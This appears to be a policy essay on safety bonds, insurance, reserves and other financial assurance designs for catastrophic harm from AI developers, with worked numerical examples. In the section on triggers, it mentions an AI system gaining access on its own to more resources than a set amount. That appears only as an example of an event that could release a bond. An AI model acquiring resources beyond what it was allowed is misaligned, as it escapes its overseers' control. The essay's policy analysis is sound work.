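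In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a problem of this kind. People have too little experience of extreme warming to rule out terrible outcomes, so the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity rises. As people become poorer, each dollar they lose matters more to them. In Weitzman's model, the value of the loss can rise faster than its probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. An AI system that might cause an unprecedented disaster seems to fit the same description.

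William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions, including that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Robert Pindyck showed that the expected loss is finite if the value of an extra dollar has a limit. With such a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that an analyst could set a limit, but argued that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen.

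How much the cap affects the average loss depends on how fast the probability of larger losses falls. In the accident example, capping the loss at $1 trillion gives an average of $7.9 billion, and raising the cap to $100 trillion increases the average to only $12.5 billion. If the probability falls more slowly, so that the loss has to quadruple before the chance of exceeding it halves, the average is about $62 billion with the lower cap and $631 billion with the higher one. Someone estimating the expected harm from AI would need to know how fast the probability falls, and there are too few disasters to show it.

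This difficulty matters less to whoever posts the bond. A developer or its backer can lose at most $1 billion on a $1 billion bond, and the public bears any harm beyond that. The expected forfeiture is therefore finite, however heavy the tail of the harm distribution is.

### Trout's survey of experts

Trout's proposal for government insurance, the risk-based fee described earlier, would use expert opinion to fill the gap in the evidence. Developers would pay the fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate, perhaps once a year, how likely an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power was to cause each one. The experts would include the developers, because they know things about their systems that outsiders do not.

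Nobody can check most of these answers, since the disasters may never happen. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

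Information score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose experts are asked whether the chance of a certain disaster exceeds 1%. They predict on average (using a geometric mean) that 25% will answer yes and 75% no, but 40% answer yes and 60% no. Each expert who answered yes scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, and each who answered no scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards experts for predicting the shares accurately, so that they take the predictions seriously.

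Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly because people usually treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the chance exceeds 1% might expect 45% of the group to answer "yes", while an expert who disagrees might expect only 20% to do so. The average prediction will fall between these figures, so the first expert expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, which would give it a good score. The second expert likewise expects "no" to score better. Honesty is the best strategy only if each expert believes that most of the others are honest and has no other reason to lie.

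Developers also have a reason to give low estimates, because lower estimates mean lower fees. If a fee depended on the average of 100 answers, one developer that said 0% instead of 2% would lower the average by 0.02 percentage points. For a $50 billion disaster, that would save the developer $10 million. Trout suggests making the survey payments large enough to outweigh such savings, or leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded and reward people who reported collusion.

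Trout would also use the money to match contributions to safety research, with a formula that favors projects with many backers. The formula squares the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no match.

The survey would collect experts' beliefs, which could all be wrong in the same direction. Trout acknowledges that the scoring method needs more testing. The agency would also still have to put a price on each disaster, and for extinction that is harder than estimating the probability. If extinction is priced at $116 quadrillion, even a one-in-a-million chance would produce a fee of $116 billion. The survey is more useful when the agency can estimate a disaster's cost but not its probability.

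### Maximum probable loss

The FAA's rule for space launches shows how a regulator can set financial assurance for rare accidents. *Financial Responsibility* (eCFR, 2006), part of the US federal regulations, defines the maximum probable loss as the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from a launch. For harm to the public, a loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million.

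FAA analysts simulate thousands of ways a rocket could fail. For each one, a computer model estimates where the debris would land, how many people it would hit and how likely that failure is. The analysts add up the results to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. If the chance of 30 or more casualties were exactly one in ten million, they would multiply 30 by $3 million to get $90 million, and then account for property damage. The company must buy that much insurance or show in another way that it can pay.

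The requirement cannot exceed $500 million or the most insurance available worldwide at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. Congress planned for the government to pay claims above the company's share, up to about $3 billion in 2016 dollars, if lawmakers approved the money. The industry committee reported that requirements were often around $100 million and argued that $300 million to $400 million would probably be unachievable across the industry.

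Officials chose the one-in-ten-million threshold to avoid a requirement of zero, not on the basis of insurance data. In 1996 they thought the chance of a launch from a federal site hurting a member of the public was at most about one in a million. A threshold of one in a million would therefore have produced a requirement of zero, which they believed Congress did not intend. The committee wanted to move the threshold to one in a million, partly because about 1,000 US launches had injured no bystanders. That record is weak evidence about such small probabilities. If n launches have caused no injuries, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible chance of injury per launch at about 3 ÷ n, which here is 1 in 333.

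The choice of threshold would matter even more for AI. In the example with three disasters, a threshold of 1 in 100 gives a bond of $1.42 billion, 1 in 1,000 gives $50 billion, and 1 in ten million gives $14.2 trillion. If a regulator used the launch threshold and believed a model had even a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the rule would require an impossibly large sum, so a legal ceiling would set the actual amount.

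AI developers also have no equivalent of the FAA's simulations, which rely on physics to predict where debris will fall and census data to determine where people live. No comparable simulation predicts what an AI agent will do after a failure or what a criminal might do with a stolen model. A regulator could still borrow the scheme's structure by requiring security for a specified accident and saying openly who would pay for anything worse.

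### The worst case, with refunds

Ecological economists proposed handling uncertainty by collecting too much money at first and returning some of it later. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, would charge a company for known environmental damage and also require it to post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. The money would earn interest in escrow, held by a third party, and would pay for repairs and compensation if damage occurred.

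Under Costanza and Cornwell's proposal, the company would get back part of the bond, with interest, whenever it could show that the worst case had not happened or would be less serious than feared. A body resembling a court would settle disputes using the latest independent science. The company would have to prove its case, since it would profit from the activity.

This gives a company a reason to study its own risks. Suppose a developer posts a $10 billion bond, and the money costs 10 percentage points a year more than it earns in escrow, or $1 billion a year. If the developer spent $200 million on research and used the results to persuade the regulator to reduce the bond to $6 billion, it would save $400 million a year. Costanza and Cornwell expected the cost of tying up the money to be minimal on average, but that seems too optimistic for a company that depends on investors who want high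 returns. They also accepted that the bond would favor large companies, but argued that a business unable to bear the responsibility should not pass the cost of possible damage to the public.

The regulator has to be able to name the worst case. Perrings suggested adding the expected loss from the familiar parts of an activity to a "focus loss" from the unfamiliar parts, which is roughly the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise the decision-maker. This excludes fanciful disasters, but it makes the amount depend on what officials find believable. Perrings gave the example of the Chernobyl accident, which may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants but made people much more willing to believe one could happen.

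The largest plausible harm from AI could exceed what any company could post. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, list companies' limited access to cash among the main obstacles even for ordinary environmental bonds. Deciding when to refund the money would also be hard. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a developer would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to show from experience alone that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 1,000. It would have to rely on tests instead, and a model that passed them could become more dangerous when users gave it new tools. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not recall them after the refund.

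### The smallest sum that induces care

A regulator that mainly wants to change a developer's conduct can work backwards from a precaution:

B = C ÷ (p₀ − p₁)

Here B is the bond, C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, and p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a disaster without and with it. The $5 million safeguard reduces the chance by about 0.55 percentage points, which gives the $908 million in the table. The same formula gives the $20 billion that the developer in the previous section needed to have at stake. In both cases the bond has to put new money at risk.

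To use this rule, the regulator only has to know that the harm is larger than the bond, since otherwise the safeguard would not be worth its cost. For a $20 billion bond, it would have to conclude that the disaster would be at least as bad as about 1,400 deaths, valued at $14.2 million each. It would not have to decide whether the harm was $50 billion or $50 trillion.

The regulator would, however, need to know how much the safeguard reduces the risk. If a $200 million safeguard cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points instead of one, the bond would have to be $200 billion. The developer would also have to agree with the estimate. A regulator that knew this much about one safeguard could require it directly, so the rule is more useful when the regulator has only a rough idea of what good precautions cost and achieve.

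### Which figures a regulator could defend

The most defensible amount would be based on a specified accident with ordinary kinds of loss. If an accident killed 100 people and destroyed $500 million of property, claims would total $800 million to $1.1 billion at $3 million to $6 million per death. Using the value of a statistical life for each death instead would raise the total to $1.92 billion. Officials could then explain every part of a $1 billion or $2 billion bond without estimating the probability of the accident. They would still have to justify choosing 100 deaths instead of 1,000, much as the FAA had to choose a threshold.

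The bond amount could include some privacy violations by using fixed payments for them. A developer could easily challenge survey estimates of lost trust in court, so a regulator would do better to leave those estimates out of the amount and deal with that harm in other ways.

The harm from one million deaths can be valued only roughly, in the trillions of dollars. That estimate might help a government decide how strictly to regulate a model, but no developer could post a bond that large. No amount of money could compensate for collapse or extinction. A bond might still make such a disaster less likely if the precautions that prevent a 100-death accident also reduce the larger danger, but its amount would have to be based on what those precautions cost and how well they work.

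## Whose money is lost under each proposal

A homeowner's equity absorbs the first loss on a house, and the homeowner also decides whether to keep paying the mortgage. The third premise requires a safety bond to work the same way, with the developer controlling the risk and losing its own money first. Most published proposals for AI instead put an insurer's, an investor's or a rival's money at stake, and the risk affects the developer mainly through the price it pays.

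### The developer's own cash

In the simplest design, the developer gives cash to an independent custodian, which keeps it in Treasury bills. If the trigger occurs, the custodian pays victims or a public fund, and the developer's shareholders bear the loss. Otherwise the developer collects the interest and gets the money back when the bond ends.

The developer pays for this arrangement even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a $10 billion bond earns 4% a year and the developer's investors expect 12%. The yearly cost is:

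$10 billion × (12% − 4%) = $800 million

If the chance of forfeiture is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $100 million, one-eighth of the cost of locking up the money.

The $800 million cost is probably an overestimate for a company with easy access to capital. Investors expect 12% because AI is risky, but Treasury bills carry almost no risk. A company that holds more of them is a safer investment, so its investors should accept a slightly lower overall return. The full cost applies when money is scarce and the developer has to give up computing power or research to fund the bond.

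If the bond is a fixed sum, this cost does not reward safety, because a careful developer and a careless one both pay $800 million. The regulator could reward safety by refunding part of the bond, as Costanza and Cornwell proposed. A $2.5 billion refund would save the developer $200 million a year, enough to pay for the safeguard in the earlier examples, but the developer would then have less to lose.

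A homeowner both makes the decisions and owns the equity, whereas at a company executives decide when to release a model and shareholders lose the bond. An executive who owns 1% of the company would bear $100 million of a $10 billion forfeiture, but a manager paid only a salary would bear none of it directly.

Few published proposals would have a frontier developer deposit its own cash and forfeit it after a defined harm. The closest model is the environmental bond that Costanza and Perrings proposed in 1990. Most AI proposals rely instead on other people's money or on a general duty to hold capital.

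### Surety bonds

The surety, the third party behind a surety bond, is usually an insurance company that charges a yearly fee. At a fee of 2%, a $1 billion bond would cost $20 million a year. The developer must repay whatever the surety pays out, so the surety has more reason to check the developer's finances than its safety work.

If a developer with $5 billion caused $2 billion of harm, the surety would pay the first $1 billion and the developer would repay the surety. The developer would also pay the other $1 billion, so the full $2 billion would come from its own money.

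After a $50 billion disaster, the developer could not repay the surety in full from its $5 billion. The surety would have a claim for $1 billion, and the victims would have claims for the remaining $49 billion. If these claims ranked equally and there were no other creditors, the surety and the victims would each recover 10 cents on the dollar.

| After a $50 billion disaster | No bond | $1 billion surety bond | Surety bond backed by $1 billion of the developer's cash |
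|---|---|---|---|
| Developer loses | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Surety loses | – | $0.9 billion | $0 |
| Victims receive | $5 billion | $5.9 billion | $5 billion |

The surety loses its own money only when the developer can't repay it. That is when a bond is most needed, but sureties try to avoid that situation, often by asking financially weak companies for collateral. If the surety demands cash for the full amount of the bond, the developer has in effect posted a cash bond and paid a fee as well.

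### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in AI Frontiers, propose raising the money from outside investors. Their model is the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. It would work as follows:

1. The developer issues the bond through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds the money.
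2. Hedge funds and other professional investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined disaster occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose it. If not, they eventually get it back.

The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge linked to the developer's safety practices. Independent assessors would score those practices on a new Catastrophic Risk Index, so safer developers would pay less. Developers would have to disclose information about their risks and submit to outside audits.

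Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds also demand a reward for uncertainty, which has historically been about two to five times the expected loss. Because AI risk is so hard to estimate, Reti and Weil use a multiple of four to six:

Yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money raised

Reti and Weil then estimate how much cover the industry could buy. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million of cover at 14%, or $500 million at 10%. They describe this as a floor, and think legal requirements and growing confidence could expand the market to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

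The $10 million figure is a guess at what developers would be willing to pay, given that they already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. It is not based on the size of the harm. Even $500 million would cover only 1% of the damage from a $50 billion disaster.

The catastrophe bond may cost the developer more than posting its own cash. A $500 million cash bond would cost $50 million a year, with $40 million from the same 8-point difference in returns and $10 million in expected forfeiture. The catastrophe bond would cost $50 million to $70 million a year. Its main financial advantage is that the developer doesn't have to find $500 million at the start.

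The investors' money also has the opposite effect to a forfeitable bond. If a developer caused $2 billion of harm and could pay for all of it, the investors' $500 million would reduce the developer's bill to $1.5 billion. Reti and Weil present this protection as a reason for developers to buy the bonds voluntarily.

Investors may be less enthusiastic because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, whereas a hurricane has little effect on most of an investor's other holdings. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks.

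*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is more skeptical about the size of the market. It notes that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. The bonds are expensive because investors must put up the whole sum in advance, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies.

### AI risk bonds and the yield investors demand

A related academic proposal, the AI risk bond, would also place investors' money in escrow. It is meant for unexpected behavior by current systems, such as exploiting a loophole in their instructions, not for extreme catastrophes. Each developer would issue its own bond and define the event that forfeits the money. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the bond's terms, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

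The proposal includes a model of that return. It represents the AI system's effect on the world as a number, Z, which is negative when the system does harm. Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with an average of μ and a spread of s. Investors lose everything if Z is at or below a threshold, τ. The chance of this is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))

Investors can choose between the bond and a safe asset that returns r for each dollar invested. They dislike risk, and a measures how strongly. In a competitive market, the bond must be just as attractive as the safe asset, so its return when no disaster occurs, R, must satisfy:

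R − r = (1 ÷ a) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × e^(a × r))]

The table shows the extra return, R − r, if the safe asset pays 4% (r = 1.04).

| Investors' estimate of the chance of loss | Extra return if a = 1 | Extra return if a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 2% | 3.8 points | 11.7 points |
| 5% | 10.1 points | 42.7 points |

The more cautious investors would demand 11.7 percentage points for a 2% chance of loss, within Reti and Weil's range of 10% to 14%. No return would attract these investors if they thought the chance of loss was above about 7.4%.

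In this model, a developer can lower its costs by making the system's average effect better (a higher μ) or its behavior more predictable to investors (a lower s). If a is 2.5, reducing s by about 15% would cut the estimated chance of loss from 2% to 1% and the extra return from 11.7 to 5.4 points. Disclosure could have this effect even if the system became no safer, because the return depends on what investors believe.

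The developer could get the same reduction by moving the threshold about 18% further from the average outcome, so that the bond paid out less often. The model implies that investors would accept a lower return for a narrow trigger, because they would be less likely to lose their money. Supporters of the proposal expect the opposite, that investors will demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. Investors do have reason to object to vague terms, but any objection to terms that rarely pay would have to come from someone acting for the victims.

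The logistic distribution is also a generous assumption, because its probability of extreme outcomes falls quickly, unlike in the fat-tailed risks that make AI disasters so hard to value. A developer that made its product more useful would also raise μ, which would lower the modeled probability of a disaster even if the developer had done nothing more to prevent one.

### Whether a price can replace the developer's loss

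In both kinds of bond, investors lose the principal, so the developer's incentive has to come from the coupon or yield. This incentive can be strong for each dollar of cover. Suppose a safeguard cuts the expected loss on a $500 million catastrophe bond from 2% to 1%, and investors keep demanding the same multiple of expected loss. The developer's yearly payment would fall from $50–70 million to $25–35 million. If the developer had $500 million of its own cash at stake instead, the same safeguard would save it only $5 million in expected forfeiture.

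However, a developer can't save more than it pays, so one that pays $10 million a year could save at most $10 million, no matter how safe it became. To save $200 million a year by halving its risk, a developer would need to be paying $400 million, which would buy between $2.9 billion and $4 billion of cover. That one developer would then need roughly as much cover as Reti and Weil hope the whole market might eventually supply.

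The price must also respond to real improvements in safety. If the index captured only a fifth of the improvement, the $200 million saving would shrink to $40 million. Developers might then improve only the safety practices that raised their score and neglect the rest. Trout and colleagues point out that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and that someone would still have to carry out a costly risk assessment before a bond could be sold.

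The coupon also would not reward an emergency shutdown system that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $1 billion if the bond paid out in full either way.

Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would indicate that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors did not understand the terms or already owned too many AI shares.

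Like an insurance premium, the price would affect even a developer that thinks a disaster is almost impossible. But it could provide most of the deterrence only if the market were much larger than the initial estimate and the assessments were much better than any now available.

### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would pay premiums and some of each loss. The insurer would hold the premiums along with its own capital and pay people with valid claims.

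Weil compares this with the FRONTIER Act's licensed outside verifiers. A developer could choose a lenient verifier, much as companies issuing mortgage securities chose lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. An insurer could also hire the same experts a verifier would, and the government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

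Weil argues that insurers could keep up with rapid changes in AI by writing yearly policies that cover a developer's whole business. A major new training run or the publication of a model's weights would prompt a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open with the insurer.

Insurers can be judgment-proof too. If an insurer with $5 billion of capital sold $20 billion of cover, it could lose no more than its $5 billion, and competition could push it to charge too little for larger disasters. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not cover.

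Another proposal would require the most ambitious AI labs to carry insurance for between $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. If the chance of a full payout were 1% a year, claims would cost an average of $100 million to $1 billion a year. At Reti and Weil's estimate of five to seven times the expected loss, annual premiums would be $500 million to $700 million for $10 billion of coverage and $5 billion to $7 billion for $100 billion. The proposal describes evasion by some companies as the most likely result, because it is difficult to define which research is risky enough to need insurance.

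A developer could also insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Any payout would then come from the developer's own group, and the captive might hold much less than the policy promised. This resembles the seller-funded down payment, where the money came from a party that was not supposed to supply it. Trout argues that any insurance requirement should forbid captives that serve a single company and cover only catastrophic risks, since routine ones would distract insurers from the harms that matter most.

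*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes dividing losses among three layers. Developers would pay the premiums for mandatory private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against extreme events. Taxpayers could therefore bear much of the largest losses.

### Insurers are pulling back

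These proposals need insurers to sell far more cover than they do now. Trout and colleagues report that policies written specifically for AI cover up to $50 million. A $10 billion requirement would be 200 times that amount.

Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that do not mention AI, such as cyber and general liability insurance. An insurer may therefore have to pay for AI losses that it did not consider when it set the premium.

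Insurers have started to remove this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Its forms underpin about 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some insurers have gone further. Berkley, for example, has introduced exclusions that remove AI risk completely from several types of policy, including those that protect company directors.

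Trout and colleagues found that state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers submitted. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats insurers' withdrawal as a threat to the use of AI and proposes four government measures to build a better market.

Insurers' main difficulty is that many customers could suffer losses at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of businesses' AI systems, so one fault could cause thousands of claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon calls such losses "aggregated, systemic, correlated" in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business). A mortgage lender has a similar problem when house prices fall nationwide.

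Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, ordinary AI insurance policies exclude losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model. This would keep insurers solvent, but it would also remove cover for the failures a safety bond is meant to address.

Some insurers still cover AI risks. Weil notes that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover losses from chatbot errors. Trout and colleagues think businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect that private insurers can absorb, with some strain, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Until that capacity exists, a law requiring $10 billion of commercial insurance could stop a developer from operating because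 nobody would sell it a policy.

### Capital reserves like those of banks

Banking rules require a bank to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. The required amount rises with the riskiness of the bank's loans. A proposal to adapt these rules for AI would set a reserve as a percentage of a developer's revenue from selling its models' output:

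| Type of model | Reserve, as a share of revenue | Reserve on $10 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system with mostly verified outputs | 1–3% | $100–300 million |
| General frontier model that has passed audits and outside testing | 5–10% | $500 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

The percentages are illustrative and not based on data on losses, but they show how a developer can save on the cost of capital by being safer. If a developer with $10 billion of revenue cut its reserve from 35% to 10% of revenue, it would free up $2.5 billion. At a capital cost of 8 percentage points, that would save $200 million a year, enough to pay for the safeguard in the earlier examples.

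With a reserve, the developer's own money is still the first to be lost, but victims are less protected than with a bond because the developer holds the money and other creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy. Bank capital is also a source of funding that a bank can use to make loans, rather than cash it must set aside. If the banking rules were simply copied, an AI developer could spend its shareholders' money on data centers and still meet the requirement, even though the data centers might lose most of their value in a disaster. The rule would have to require safe assets that the developer could sell quickly.

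Like a revenue-based bond, the reserve would be small for a new company with a dangerous model or for a company that gave its model away.

### Making other developers pay

Under the plan that Friedman (2025) details in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, on Oxford Law Blogs, other developers would pay what the responsible one cannot. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

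Suppose Developer A has $5 billion and causes $50 billion of harm. The other developers owe the remaining $45 billion. If a $200 million safeguard at Developer A would have cut the yearly chance of this disaster by one percentage point, it would also have lowered the amount each rival could expect to owe.

| Developer | Share of the remaining harm | Payment after the disaster | Yearly benefit from A's safeguard |
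|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $18 billion | $180 million |
| C | 30% | $13.5 billion | $135 million |
| D | 20% | $9 billion | $90 million |
| E | 10% | $4.5 billion | $45 million |

No rival would pay the $200 million for the safeguard by itself, but together they would gain $450 million from it. They would have to cooperate by sharing the cost or pressuring Developer A. Friedman suggests that companies could agree on safety practices and outside audits, and that Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal.

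Developer A's incentive to take care would hardly change, because it still has only $5 billion to lose. It might even take less care if it expected rivals to pay part of a bill it could have covered. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. But bankruptcy could interrupt that company's safety work or allow a less careful rival to buy its technology, so he also considers having rivals pay above a fixed dollar threshold and treating their payments as loans that the company must repay.

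The formula may do little to reward care, because computing power, model size and revenue measure how large a developer is, and a safeguard would not reduce any of them. The plan also sets no money aside in advance, so regulators would have to collect $45 billion from AI companies just after an AI disaster, when their share prices had probably fallen and investors were reluctant to lend to them.

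A narrower rule could apply only to the companies that helped build the AI model. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation defines a "chain of development" that includes the original developer and any company that later fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular purpose). These companies had some control over the system, whereas a rival may have had none.

### A mutual insurer owned by developers

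In September 2026, Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual insurer that would collect the industry's money in advance. Its policyholders would own it, and it would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They cite the US nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, as a precedent, and expect commercial insurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money.

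Suppose five developers each put $2 billion into a mutual, and each must pay the first $3 billion of any harm it causes. If one caused $13 billion of harm, it would pay $3 billion and the mutual would pay the other $10 billion. The responsible developer would lose $5 billion, including its contribution, and the other four would lose $2 billion each.

Pooling costs less than separate bonds. At a cost of 8 percentage points, the mutual's $10 billion would cost its members $800 million a year in total. If each developer had to post its own $10 billion bond, the five would lock up $50 billion at a cost of $4 billion a year. The saving depends on the developers not having disasters at the same time, which is less certain for companies that use similar methods and chips. The mutual would also need new money after a single large claim.

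The mutual's members would have a strong reason to watch each other, and they would understand the technology better than most insurers. But they would also be judging their competitors, and might set standards that suited themselves or make it hard for a new company to join. If the law required membership, the mutual could decide who was allowed to build frontier AI.

The people behind this proposal have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout works there. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which the three wrote, describes the company's work developing standards, audits and risk models for insurers. AIUC did not fund Trout's 2025 research on regulation by insurance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has many co-authors who work elsewhere. Still, much of the case for a mutual depends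 on how its supporters interpret the history of other industries, and no frontier AI mutual exists to test it.

### The designs compared

The third premise holds most clearly for a cash bond. It can also hold for a surety bond, a capital reserve or shared liability, but only up to what the developer can pay. It holds for catastrophe bonds and insurance only if the developer must cover the first part of each loss. For example, a $500 million catastrophe bond could require the developer to post the first $100 million in cash and investors to supply the other $400 million. Losses would then come out of the developer's $100 million before the investors' money, just as a mortgage lender loses money only after the homeowner's 20% equity is gone.

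| Design | Who puts up the money | Who holds it | Who loses it | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | Developer | Independent custodian | Developer | Victims or a public fund |
| Surety bond | Surety, for a fee | Surety | Developer if it can repay, otherwise the surety | Regulator, on behalf of victims |
| Catastrophe bond | Outside investors | Special-purpose vehicle | Investors | People with claims against the developer |
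| AI risk bond | Outside investors | Escrow account | Investors | Victims of the event the developer defined |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, for a premium | Insurer | Developer up to an agreed amount, then the insurer | People with valid claims |
| Bank-style reserve | Developer | Developer | Developer | Creditors, including victims who win in court |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody in advance | Each developer keeps its own | Responsible developer, then its rivals | Victims the responsible developer cannot pay |
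| Mutual insurer | All member developers | The mutual | Responsible developer up to an agreed amount, then all members | People with valid claims |

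## What event forfeits the bond, and who decides

A mortgage lender learns of a default from its own accounts. The contract states how much the borrower owes and when, so the two sides rarely argue about whether the borrower paid. The lender doesn't have to show why the borrower missed a payment. A borrower who lost a job owes the same as one who gambled the money away.

The sixth premise is that a safety bond could have a trigger about as clear as a missed payment. Such a trigger would be hard to write because someone would have to decide whether a harm was serious enough, whether an AI system caused it, and which developer was responsible for that system.

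### Court awards, measurable events and industry-wide losses

In their AI Frontiers article on catastrophe bonds, Reti and Weil compare three kinds of trigger. A court award is likely to be accurate, but victims may wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, allows a faster payout, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. The third option is to pay out when AI-related losses across the industry pass a set level. This avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but it can weaken each company's reason to be careful.

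A bond's effect on incentives depends on how often the responsible developer would lose its money. Suppose five developers each post a $1 billion cash bond, and a safeguard at one of them would cut its yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If that developer were certain to forfeit its whole bond after a disaster, the safeguard would be worth $10 million a year to it. The table shows how this value falls under invented but plausible assumptions.

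| Trigger | Assumption | When the money moves | Yearly value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Victims have a 60% chance of winning | Years after the disaster | $6 million |
| Measurable event | The trigger catches 80% of disasters | Days or weeks after someone detects the event | $8 million |
| Industry-wide losses | The five developers split a $1 billion forfeiture equally | Months later, once someone has added up the losses | $2 million |

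A measurable event does best in the table, but the table leaves out false alarms. If the trigger also had a 3% yearly chance of going off by mistake, whatever the developer did, those mistakes would cost the developer an average of $30 million a year. The safeguard would be no more valuable, because it would not prevent them.

The industry-wide trigger would give a stronger incentive if every developer forfeited its full $1 billion after any disaster. The safeguard would again be worth $10 million to the company considering it, but the company would also pay for its four rivals' mistakes. Reti and Weil suggest that their safety-linked premiums could restore some of the incentive. A cash bond has no premium, so a regulator would have to vary each developer's share of the forfeiture instead.

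### Freezing the money first and paying later

Reti and Weil also describe combining two triggers. A specified technical failure would place the money in escrow, and it would be paid out once a court confirmed liability. With a cash bond, the money is already in a separate account, so the failure would stop the developer from getting it back. The regulator could also require a second bond before the developer continued to operate.

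This makes false alarms much cheaper. If tying up money costs 8% a year, posting a second $1 billion bond for two years would cost $160 million, while forfeiting the first bond by mistake would cost $1 billion. A regulator could therefore choose a fairly sensitive trigger for the freeze and leave the harder questions to a court.

A freeze also reduces the benefit of dragging out a lawsuit. For a developer that can earn 12% a year on its money, paying $1 billion in six years is equivalent to paying about $507 million today. If the $1 billion is frozen in Treasury bills earning 4%, the same delay lowers the cost only to about $836 million in today's terms.

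But victims still have to wait for the judgment. The bond could release a small part of the money at once, say 10%, for medical care and emergency repairs. If the court then found that the developer was not liable, the government would have to repay it.

### How laws and bills define a catastrophe

Laws and proposed bills have already tried to define how much harm is catastrophic, though not to determine when a bond is forfeited. In the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the ARCH Act, the definition determines when a developer is strictly liable. In Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, it would determine when the government could block a model. California's SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks that developers must address in their safety frameworks.

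| | ARCH Act | Anthropic's draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | At least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Financial threshold | Over $1 billion in property damage | Over $1 billion in damages | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Infrastructure | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | No separate test | No separate test |
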